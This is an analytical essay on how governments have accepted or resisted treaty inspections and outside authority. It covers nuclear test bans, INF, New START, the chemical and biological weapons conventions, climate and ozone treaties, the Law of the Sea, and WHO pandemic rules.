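In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and began talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. Tests in the atmosphere release radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but a small underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismometer. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), scientists from both sides had agreed that summer that 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The scientists did not settle who would staff the posts or who could order a visit to the site of a suspicious tremor.

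The Soviets at first wanted what amounted to a veto over each inspection. They later dropped that demand, and the argument turned to the number of inspections a year.

| | Western request | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |

The figures come from TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), and a joint letter by Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

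The gap between three and seven inspections mattered. The American figure of 20 came from a plan to check a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If ten of these were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 90% chance of finding at least one test with 20 visits, 53% with seven and 27% with three. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but a government planning only one or two secret tests would run much less risk of being caught.

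The Soviet Union was willing to accept three inspections but not seven, which suggests that it did not object to foreign inspectors on principle. Khrushchev told Kennedy that he thought inspection unnecessary and had offered it only to get an agreement, but he talked more about spies. "You cannot sneak spies into our bedroom," he said, according to TIME's *Russia*, and he wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. He had some grounds for suspicion, since Eisenhower had hoped that inspection would help open up Soviet society, and an American spy plane had come down in the Soviet Union in May 1960. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precautions against spying while inspectors travelled to a site.

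Wounded pride and domestic politics seem to have influenced the Soviet position on inspections by early 1963. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had said two to four inspections would be enough, but the negotiator insisted he had said eight to ten. Georgi Zhukov, a Soviet official, told the American editor Norman Cousins that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy turned down three, as Rusk recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*. According to Cousins's later account, Khrushchev complained that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections and the American reply had made him look foolish. He said it would not happen again.

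Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, suspected in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* that Khrushchev might be unable to accept more than three inspections a year for internal political reasons. He also noted that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He suggested a quota of 15 visits over five years for the whole country and another ten for the Kuriles alone. Khrushchev could then have said that he had kept to three a year, while the Americans could have made up to seven visits in a single year. The plan would have been a good test of Soviet motives, because a government worried about secrets had little reason to refuse visits to places with few of them. The negotiators settled for a partial test ban instead.

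It is unclear whether Washington would have ratified a full test ban even if Khrushchev had accepted seven inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the administration in April 1963 that the United States could keep its superiority in nuclear weapons only through energetic testing. Both governments were also trying to win over public opinion, which CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists among the problems in the talks, along with doubts about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing.

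The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could check the others with its own aircraft and instruments. Kennedy and Khrushchev were keener on an agreement after the Cuban missile crisis, but they still did not agree on inspectors. The treaty did not ban underground tests, which continued for decades.

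### Americans at Votkinsk, Soviets in Utah

The Soviet position changed between 1986 and 1988. In September 1986 Moscow agreed at a conference in Stockholm to let foreign inspectors observe military exercises on Soviet soil. The INF Treaty of December 1987 went much further. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them by mid-1991. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and fewer after that. Each could also keep up to 30 resident inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years, the Americans at Votkinsk and the Soviets near a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

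The scanner at the factory gate made this arrangement easier to accept, but engineers designed the scanner after Soviet leaders had become willing to discuss inspection. The security stakes had already changed in late 1983, when the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners feared these missiles could reach command posts in the western Soviet Union within minutes, and the treaty removed them. Soviet negotiators had first responded to the deployment by walking out of the talks, so the new danger did not produce an agreement by itself.

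The clearest difference was that Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending, took power in 1985. The United States had offered to eliminate the missiles entirely in November 1981, but Soviet leaders would not consider it then. In *No Losers*, Perkovich describes the offer as a hawkish administration's attempt to win support in Congress for new weapons. Gorbachev accepted it in 1987, to general surprise.

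Nobody measured whether Soviet citizens or officials had become less proud of their country, but they had reason to feel humiliated in May 1987, when a West German teenager flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. If wounded pride makes governments shut out foreigners, the incident should have made the Soviet government less willing to admit foreign inspectors. But Gorbachev used it to dismiss his defence minister and other senior officers, which left the military less able to resist him.

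### Challenge inspections and their exceptions

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997, has the most intrusive inspection rule that most countries have ever accepted. Any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in that country, public or private. The accused government has no right to refuse. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

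The United States had asked for even stronger inspections in 1984, when Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would have let inspectors go almost anywhere at short notice. The Soviet Union objected until August 1987, when its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, announced that it would accept challenge inspections without a right of refusal. American defence and intelligence officials then had to think about Soviet inspectors at their own secret sites. In 1991, with Bush now president, the United States proposed weaker rules.

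The negotiators settled on "managed access", which British officials had tried out in practice inspections at their own military sites. Inspectors first secure the site's perimeter so they can check vehicles leaving. The host government then bargains with them over what they may see. It can remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. It must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and if it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, these rules are meant to limit exposure while keeping enough chance of detection.

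The United States limited inspections further in domestic law. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. Congress's implementing act of 1998 lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention allows no such refusal. The act also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. This ban could protect trade secrets, because a sample can reveal how a company makes its product. The presidential veto is harder to explain this way, since managed access already protects secrets. It looks more like a wish to keep the final say, as attachment to sovereignty would predict, though that attachment did not keep the United States out of the convention.

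In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, no member demanded a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how the convention's most intrusive rule would work against a country that resisted. Governments may have feared revealing their intelligence sources or provoking a challenge in return. By July 2023, however, international inspectors had used routine inspections to verify the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

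### A protocol both too weak and too intrusive

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspections. A special conference in September 1994 told negotiators to strengthen it (Dando and Whitby, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, 2025), and talks on an inspection protocol began the next year. The talks collapsed after Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the other delegations on 25 July 2001 that his government could not support the draft. He said it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk" (International Information Programs, *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"*, 2001).

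Both complaints can be true. A laboratory can grow a dangerous bacterium in the equipment it uses for vaccines and clean up within hours, so a visit arranged days ahead may find nothing. The inspectors may still learn how a company makes a valuable drug, or what the host country's biodefence scientists are worried about.

Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter. The companies did distrust inspectors, partly because of a badly run trial visit to a Pfizer plant in 1994. But the Pentagon and the CIA also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts. Both agencies described the work as defensive, but inspectors might have disagreed or learned from what they saw.

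George W. Bush's administration plainly disliked commitments that limited American freedom of action. In 2001 it also rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But its nationalism was probably not necessary for its rejection of the biological weapons protocol, since Barack Obama, who was much friendlier to international institutions, declined to revive that protocol in 2009. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests that his administration may have shared the concern about burdens on biodefence research and industry.

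Other governments might have blocked the protocol anyway. Iran wanted Western countries to abolish all the export controls they coordinate, and Russia wanted to define the banned types and quantities of germs, which would have narrowed the convention. Tucker's *Biological Weapons Breakdown* reviews an account by Jez Littlewood, who followed the talks from inside and thought the draft was further from completion, but also stronger, than people said afterwards.

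### Why the Senate turned down the test ban

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, four years after the United States had stopped testing. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, when it fell 19 votes short of the two thirds it needed. The treaty provided for a network of 321 monitoring stations and for on-site inspections.

Opponents mostly complained that the inspections were too weak. The test ban treaty could not pass without senators like Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican who had supported the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Statement by Senator Lugar (R-IN) in Opposition of the CTBT*, Lugar (1999) objected that an inspection needed 30 votes on a council of 51, so the United States would have to persuade 29 other countries. Under the chemical convention, he noted, a vote was needed to stop an inspection. He also objected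 that a government could put 50 square kilometres off limits. This was less of a loophole than it sounds, because an inspection could cover up to 1,000 square kilometres and no single closed site could exceed four. Lugar doubted that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing, or that sanctions would deter anyone.

Other governments had wanted these limits on inspection to protect their secrets and sovereignty, but in Washington the limits became reasons to vote no. Concessions that make inspections acceptable to some governments can lead another to reject the treaty.

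The senators had little objection to foreign inspectors themselves. FAS notes that in 1990 the Senate voted 98 to 0 for agreements that let Soviet and American inspectors monitor large tests in each other's countries. Some opponents did appeal to national standing. One senator says in the Congressional Record that "A great nation has to be cautious" about treaties with the whole world, and that he prefers limited agreements with an end date. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, also objected that the ban would be permanent, though Clinton's safeguards included a promise to consider withdrawal if the warheads became unreliable.

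Party conflict explains the timing of the Senate's vote on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty better than verification or national feeling does. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* reports that the Senate voted 12 days after scheduling the vote, whereas the INF Treaty had received 23 days of committee hearings alone. All but four Republicans voted against the test ban treaty, eight months after the Senate had acquitted Clinton in his impeachment trial. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, an analysis by supporters of the treaty, reports that Jon Kyl said he had secured 34 votes against it by 14 September, enough to defeat it and three weeks before the hearings on verification and warhead reliability. Kyl and Schlesinger had lobbied senators privately, so some may have made up their minds on the merits.

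Kagan (1999), in *Senate Republicans' Finest Hour*, praised the senators for voting against the treaty even though polls showed that most of the public supported it.

### How the inspections of missiles ended

The resident inspectors left Votkinsk and Magna in 2001, when their 13-year term ended. According to American intelligence, Russia began flight tests of a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and left the INF Treaty in August 2019. Russia denied the violation and displayed a missile canister, but American officials said this proved nothing about the missile's range. China was not a party to the treaty and had built many missiles of the banned types, which gave both the United States and Russia another reason to want to leave it.

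New START took effect in February 2011 and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, while cloth or metal covers hid the warheads' design. The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections before pausing them in March 2020 because of Covid-19. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume, saying that Western sanctions kept its inspectors from travelling on equal terms. On 21 February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though his government said it would stay within the treaty's limits. He alleged that the West had helped Ukraine carry out recent drone attacks on Russian bomber bases, and he called it absurd to let Americans inspect those bases.

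This was a security argument of the kind Coe and Vaynman describe, but a fairly weak one. Satellites already photographed the bases, and Ukraine would have learned nothing useful from an inspection of a missile silo in Siberia. The Russian foreign ministry added that Moscow could reverse the decision if Washington changed its policy. Putin was apparently using the inspections as a bargaining chip in the war.

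National feeling ran high in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but it probably doesn't explain the refusal by itself, because an earlier surge hadn't stopped inspections. When Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, Putin's approval rating rose from the 60s to above 80% within weeks, yet American inspectors kept visiting Russian missile bases on schedule for six more years. The president, the treaty and the inspection methods were the same in both periods. The main difference was that in 2022 Russia was fighting a large war against a country the United States was arming.

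New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep its numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to restore inspections. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and a source told the newspaper in August that the two governments were not holding talks. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. That period ended in August. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

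Each side blames the other. Russia's envoy in Geneva said that the treaty lapsed because Washington wanted to use its capacity to expand its arsenal, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. American officials point to China's growing arsenal. Perkovich explains that they think they must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, which makes limits negotiated with Russia alone look too low. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), also from Sputnik, reports that Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. They reaffirmed the principle that nobody can win a nuclear war, which does not itself limit weapons.

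### The sceptics' case

Some American analysts think the United States should have expected all this. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) studies a century of agreements and argues that Washington follows treaties to the letter while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient. In her view, adversaries arm to achieve political goals and negotiate to restrict the American weapons that trouble them most. She thinks the United States wrongly assumes both that its rivals share its outlook and that talks alone can improve relations. The foreword quotes the strategist Colin Gray's joke, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?", which implies that arms control becomes possible when it is no longer needed.

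The Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons programme after promising not to in the Biological Weapons Convention, and it built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited. Russia later broke the INF Treaty. But none of these treaties had inspectors at work when the cheating began. The Biological Weapons Convention never had any, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty relied on satellites (which found the radar, and Moscow eventually dismantled it), and INF inspections had ended. While inspections under New START continued, the United States regularly certified that Russia was complying. So the cases support Dodge's distrust of promises more than they support giving up on inspection.

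Chemical weapons are a harder case for defenders of arms control, because states violated the ban despite inspections. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but hid part of its stockpile, and Russia used a nerve agent in an attempted assassination in England in 2018. Inspectors can apparently confirm that a country has destroyed thousands of tonnes of a weapon but may miss a few kilograms. Whether such inspections are good enough depends on how much harm a small hidden quantity can do.

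Perkovich accepts that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, but adds that the United States has tended to withdraw from them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although he says the other parties were complying. Unlike cheating, withdrawal is lawful and gives the other side some warning, but a government deciding whether to open its bases to inspectors has to worry about both.

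Gray's joke fits the dates fairly well. Moscow and Washington signed the INF Treaty as the Cold War wound down, the Chemical Weapons Convention came after it ended, and New START came during a brief improvement in relations. But New START inspections continued through six years of hostility after Russia annexed Crimea, when they were most useful because each side had more reason to suspect the other.

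### What changed before governments changed their minds

| Decision | National feeling | Security stakes | Means of checking | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union accepts INF inspectors, 1987 | No measured fall | New American missiles nearby | Better, but partly afterwards | New |
| United States softens its demand for chemical inspections, 1991 | No clear rise | Lower as the Cold War ended | Managed access under development | Bush had made the original proposal |
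| United States rejects the biological protocol, 2001 | Administration hostile to treaties | Little change | Poor | New, but a later president agreed |
| Russia refuses New START inspections, 2022 | High, as in 2014 | War in Ukraine | Unchanged | Same |

New leadership best explains the Soviet change, which was the largest, and a change in security stakes best explains Russia's reversal. Better verification seldom started a negotiation, but it often determined what the parties could sign. In 1963 the parties banned only the tests they could detect from a distance. In 1987 and 1993 they found ways to let inspectors in without showing them everything.

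Of these explanations, changes in national feeling fit the timing least well. No government clearly became less nationalistic before it accepted inspectors, and the patriotic surge of 2014 did not lead Russia to expel any. The comparison is limited because the INF and chemical weapons agreements both came at the end of the Cold War and are hardly independent cases. National feeling may also have influenced which leaders came to power or how they judged threats. Its direct effects are easier to see in the details of the bargaining, such as Khrushchev's refusal to be made to look foolish again and the American president's legal right to turn inspectors away.

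## Sovereignty objections in climate, ozone, sea and health treaties

Arms treaties make it hard to tell whether a government objects because it fears attack or because it values sovereignty, since foreign inspectors at a missile factory threaten both its secrets and its self-rule. Inspectors who check shipments of refrigerator gas learn nothing that would help anyone plan a war. If governments dislike outside authority for its own sake, they would also resist it in treaties on the environment, the oceans and public health, even when joining would place little burden on them. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the Senate debates treaties in public.

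### Why nobody stayed out of the ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later changes turned the cut into a ban, and every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

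The protocol has a real sovereignty cost. Two thirds of the members can vote to tighten the limits on gases it already covers, and the tighter limits also bind the members that voted against them. Rabkin's objection to outside bodies deciding what a country has promised would seem to apply, yet the US Senate approved the protocol in March 1988 by 83 votes to 0. (Members have always agreed on such changes by consensus, so no government has yet had to obey a limit it opposed.)

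The Senate had little reason to hesitate over the Montreal Protocol. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if the United States made the cuts alone. These figures depend heavily on the value the agency placed on lives saved decades later, but the benefits would still exceed the costs if they were a tenth as large. The United States therefore gained by cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

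American industry also expected to profit. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, began supporting international limits in 1986 and later sold substitutes. In *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties*, Hovi and Skodvin (2017) interviewed 14 officials and experts, one of whom recalled that American business wanted to control the market for substitutes. Hovi and Skodvin call the American commitments "shallow" because the protocol largely extended existing American rules to other countries. The word is a little strong, since the United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978 but still used the gases in refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam.

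The Montreal Protocol restricts members' trade in CFCs with non-members, largely because the United States proposed this. A country that stayed out would lose more suppliers and customers as membership grew. Suppose joining costs a country 3 units, and staying out costs it 0.1 units for each member. The country does better to join once more than 30 others have joined. If it also values its lost sovereignty at 2 units, that threshold rises to 50, and paying it 2 units to join brings the threshold back to 30. The restrictions do seem to have persuaded countries to join, though Hovi and Skodvin call the evidence for this anecdotal.

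China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They had few CFC factories, planned to build more, and saw no reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. The protocol already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 its members also set up a fund to pay the additional costs of switching to substitutes, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both governments were quick to defend their sovereignty on other matters, but they accepted binding limits here once they got the money and time they wanted.

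### Kyoto and the Byrd–Hagel resolution

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set limits on greenhouse gases for industrialised countries but not for developing ones. Five months earlier, the U.S. Senate had voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Democrat Robert Byrd of West Virginia and Republican Chuck Hagel of Nebraska. The resolution advised the president not to sign any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that bound the United States without also committing developing countries in the same period. *Senate Report 105-54* shows that both conditions applied to later agreements as well as to Kyoto.

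Neither condition mentions sovereignty. Hagel raised it in the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), as a worry "beyond the fairness and economic harm issues" in the resolution. He asked whether an international agency could inspect American companies and shut them down, and how the treaty would affect the armed forces, which burn a lot of fuel. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the issue a "red herring" and replied that the country entered trade, arms control and environmental agreements all the time without giving up its sovereignty. He added that he would also oppose an agency with powers like those Hagel described. Both men voted for the resolution.

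Senators spent far more time on jobs. Hagel cited a trade union estimate that the treaty would eliminate between 1.25 and 1.5 million jobs. Wendell Ford of Kentucky, a coal state like Byrd's, feared for miners and for factories that relied on cheap power. Byrd, unlike Hagel, thought people were probably warming the climate and that governments should act at once, but he complained that developing countries had received "a free pass". He pointed to a forecast that China would burn 42% of the world's coal by 2015, compared with 16% for the United States. China's actual share was about half.

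The objection to the treaty's cost is hard to separate from the objection to China's exemption. If factories moved from Ohio to China to escape the limits, Americans would lose jobs and emissions would not fall, so the exemption made the treaty both more expensive and less useful. Byrd was willing to give poorer countries easier targets as long as they made binding commitments from the start. He did not want to hold China back, although a neo-realist could also object that the exemption helped a rising rival.

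The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. When George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001, he repeated the resolution's two objections, that it exempted countries such as China and India and that it would harm the American economy. Cost mattered even to Canada, which had joined the protocol. Canada announced in December 2011 that it was leaving, because it had overshot its target so far that it would have had to spend billions of dollars on other countries' emission permits.

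Governments' views on enforcement also depended on whom it would affect. The Clinton administration expected the United States to keep any promise it ratified, if only because environmental groups could sue, so it wanted Kyoto to have strict penalties to make other countries keep their promises too. Hovi and Skodvin note that developing countries were at first reluctant to accept enforcement, then strongly supported it once they knew it would not apply to them.

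American opposition continued after China accepted commitments, so the exemption was probably not the main obstacle. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country, including China, set its own target, and nobody could punish a country for missing it. Barack Obama still had no prospect of winning 67 votes in the Senate, so he joined without asking it. In 2017 Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave and called this a reassertion of American sovereignty, although he also complained about lost jobs and Chinese coal plants. The United States rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Sovereignty became a more prominent objection when the treaty demanded less, which suggests that politicians do not simply raise it in proportion to the authority they would give up.

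The US Senate has approved some climate agreements. In September 2022 it voted 69 to 27 for the Kigali Amendment, which extends the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate. The amendment is binding and restricts trade with countries that stay out. American manufacturers supported it because they already made the replacements.

### The United States and the Law of the Sea

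The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, completed in 1982, sets how far from shore a country's rights extend and where foreign ships may sail. About 170 parties have joined. Ronald Reagan refused to sign it because of its rules on mining the deep seabed, which no country owns. Those rules limited production, required mining companies to share technology with developing countries, and let an International Seabed Authority decide who could mine, with no guarantee that the United States would have a say in those decisions.

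A second agreement in 1994 met most of these objections. It removed the production limits and the compulsory sharing of technology, and it guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's governing council if it joined. Bill Clinton's administration signed the new agreement that July and sent it to the Senate with the convention. Both George W. Bush and Barack Obama later asked the Senate to approve them. The Foreign Relations Committee approved them by 19 votes to 0 in 2004 and 17 to 4 in 2007, but the full Senate never voted on them.

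The convention's supporters included military and business leaders, who would normally warn about threats to national security or profits. In June 2012 six four-star admirals and generals told the committee that joining would help protect the navy's freedom to sail. The US Chamber of Commerce and the oil industry's main lobby group also testified in favour, since companies wanted secure legal title before they invested in drilling or mining far from shore. By July, 34 Republican senators had declared their opposition, enough to block the convention.

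Opponents of the convention complained mainly about sovereignty. Some feared that international tribunals would rule on American conduct. The convention lets a country exclude disputes about military activities, but one of Hovi and Skodvin's interviewees said that some senators doubted a tribunal would accept the American view of what counted as military. The committee had proposed a formal statement that each country alone decides this question, but this did not persuade the senators.

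Opponents also disliked sending American money through an international body, possibly to hostile governments. A country that extracts oil or gas more than 200 nautical miles from its shore must pay a share of the value to the Authority, which distributes it among the members. It pays nothing for the first five years, then 1% in the sixth year and one percentage point more each year, up to 7% from the twelfth year onwards. The oil companies whose production would generate these payments still wanted the United States to join, so the payments alone do not easily explain the opposition.

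Of these cases, this one gives the strongest grounds for treating attachment to sovereignty as a motive in its own right, because the armed forces did not fear attack, business did not fear losses, and verification was not in dispute. It is weaker evidence of how strong the motive is, because the United States gave up little by refusing to join. Since 1983 it has treated most of the convention's rules on navigation as customary law, which applies to both members and non-members, so senators could reject the convention on sovereignty grounds with little effect on the navy's operations. Staying out may also have become more attractive since April 2025, when Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, without the Authority's approval.

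Similar objections arose in 2012, when the US Senate considered the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. The Obama administration said the United States could meet its obligations without passing new laws, because American law already protected disabled people. The convention's committee of experts can comment on how member countries treat disabled people but cannot punish anyone. Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma objected that this "unelected" body would infringe on American sovereignty. Senator John Kerry asked when words with no legal force had ever threatened anybody. The Senate voted 61 to 38 in favor, five votes short of the two-thirds majority the convention needed.

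### The health regulations and the Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization (WHO) administers the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report dangerous outbreaks and maintain basic defences against them. After Covid-19 the Biden administration proposed amendments, and in 2024 WHO's members adopted a package that defined a "pandemic emergency" and created a committee to oversee the rules. Amendments bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline, in this case 19 July 2025.

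The Trump administration rejected the amendments the day before. In a joint statement published by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and secretary of state Marco Rubio said the amendments risked interfering with the country's "national sovereign right to make health policy". An accompanying release, HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), wrongly claimed that they would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions around the world. The regulations define WHO's emergency recommendations as non-binding advice. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the organisation cannot mandate lockdowns, according to The Standard's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms*.

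The administration also had better arguments. WHO's advice can influence a country without binding it, because officials who want to close schools can cite it. Kennedy and Rubio also thought WHO was too open to political pressure from China and called the wording of the amendments vague. Many American critics of treaties object to vagueness. Several of Hovi and Skodvin's interviewees said that the United States can accept clear obligations but distrusts open-ended ones, because other people may decide later what they mean.

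The American position on the amendments to the International Health Regulations changed with the government between 2024 and 2025, while the text and the danger from viruses stayed the same. C-Fam's *U.S. Rejects International Health Regulations Championed by Biden, With Italy and Israel* reports that Italy and Israel rejected the amendments too. As with Gorbachev and the missile inspectors, a change of leaders explains more than any change in public feeling, though some of the new leaders had risen to power partly by opposing international rules on health.

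A committee of the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, approved the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 by 124 votes to 0 with 11 abstentions, according to PAHO (2025), WHO's regional office for the Americas. The United States had left the negotiations in January 2025, when Trump announced that the country would leave WHO. According to IISD, a Canadian think tank, one clause denies WHO any authority to "direct, order, alter, or prescribe" national laws or policies, or to make countries ban travellers or take other specific measures. Negotiators wrote this clause partly to answer claims that the agreement would create a world health government. It may have reassured some of the countries that voted in favour, but Italy, Israel and Russia abstained.

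No country can sign the agreement yet. The World Health Assembly (2025) decided that signing would begin only after members adopted an annex on how countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and who receives the resulting vaccines and drugs. The agreement says that participating manufacturers should aim to give WHO access to 20% of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Members missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex and gave themselves another year.

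African countries and the European Union have each proposed a system with binding contracts for the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement. They disagree mainly about when companies must commit to sharing, but also about who should hold the samples and data (Buder, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). Under the African plan, countries or regions would keep the samples and data, and a manufacturer would have to sign a contract with WHO before using them. At talks in November, Pakistan argued that countries will share quickly when they "can see what comes back" (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). WHO members still hope to finish the annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

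Developing countries have used sovereignty in this dispute as a claim to property. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO around the start of 2007, after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might be unable to afford. It claimed sovereign rights over the virus. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a system in which companies that use flu samples give something in return, such as vaccines or money. Indonesia's objection was closer to China's and India's in the ozone talks than to an objection to outside authority on principle, because better terms could satisfy it.

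### What treaties achieve once states have joined

Getting a government to sign a treaty matters only if the treaty then changes something. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, a Canadian scholar of global health law, and his colleagues published the first review of all the quantitative research on whether treaties work. They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine their results statistically, a team member told Nautilus for *Do international treaties work?*.

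Treaties on trade and finance had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. Studies of the Convention on the Rights of the Child found the worst results, with more child labour in countries that had joined. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and then ignore them.

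The team compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance. Treaties with enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by more countries tended to do worse, perhaps because negotiators weakened the terms until everyone could agree.

A high score in these results can reflect a large study as well as a successful treaty. To combine studies that measured different things, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A study with four times as much data would typically have half the standard error, which would double the Z-statistic for the same effect. An average for a whole field can also hide successes. Countries have eliminated nearly all production of CFCs since 1987, though the economists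 James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that much of the early reduction was what each country would have chosen for itself.

The finding on enforcement is open to a similar doubt. Hovi and Skodvin argue that the United States accepts penalties mainly when it already expects to comply. If other governments do the same, treaties with penalties would do better than treaties without them, even if the penalties changed nothing. The trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol probably did change some countries' behaviour, but the review cannot show how often this happens.

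### Do sovereignty objections predict failure?

Nearly all the people Hovi and Skodvin interviewed thought sovereignty was a key to American positions on enforcement. The pattern of American decisions is less simple:

| Decision | Change expected in American behaviour | Material penalties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1988 | Moderate, with profits for some firms | Trade restrictions | Senate approved, 83 to 0 |
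| World Trade Organization, 1994 | Moderate | Trade retaliation | Senate approved, 76 to 24 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 to 2001 | Large | Shortfalls carried forward with 30% added | Never sent to the Senate |
| Law of the Sea, 1994 to 2012 | Small | None | No vote by the full Senate |
| Disabilities Convention, 2012 | Very small | None | Five votes short |
| Amended health regulations, 2025 | Small | None | Administration rejected them |

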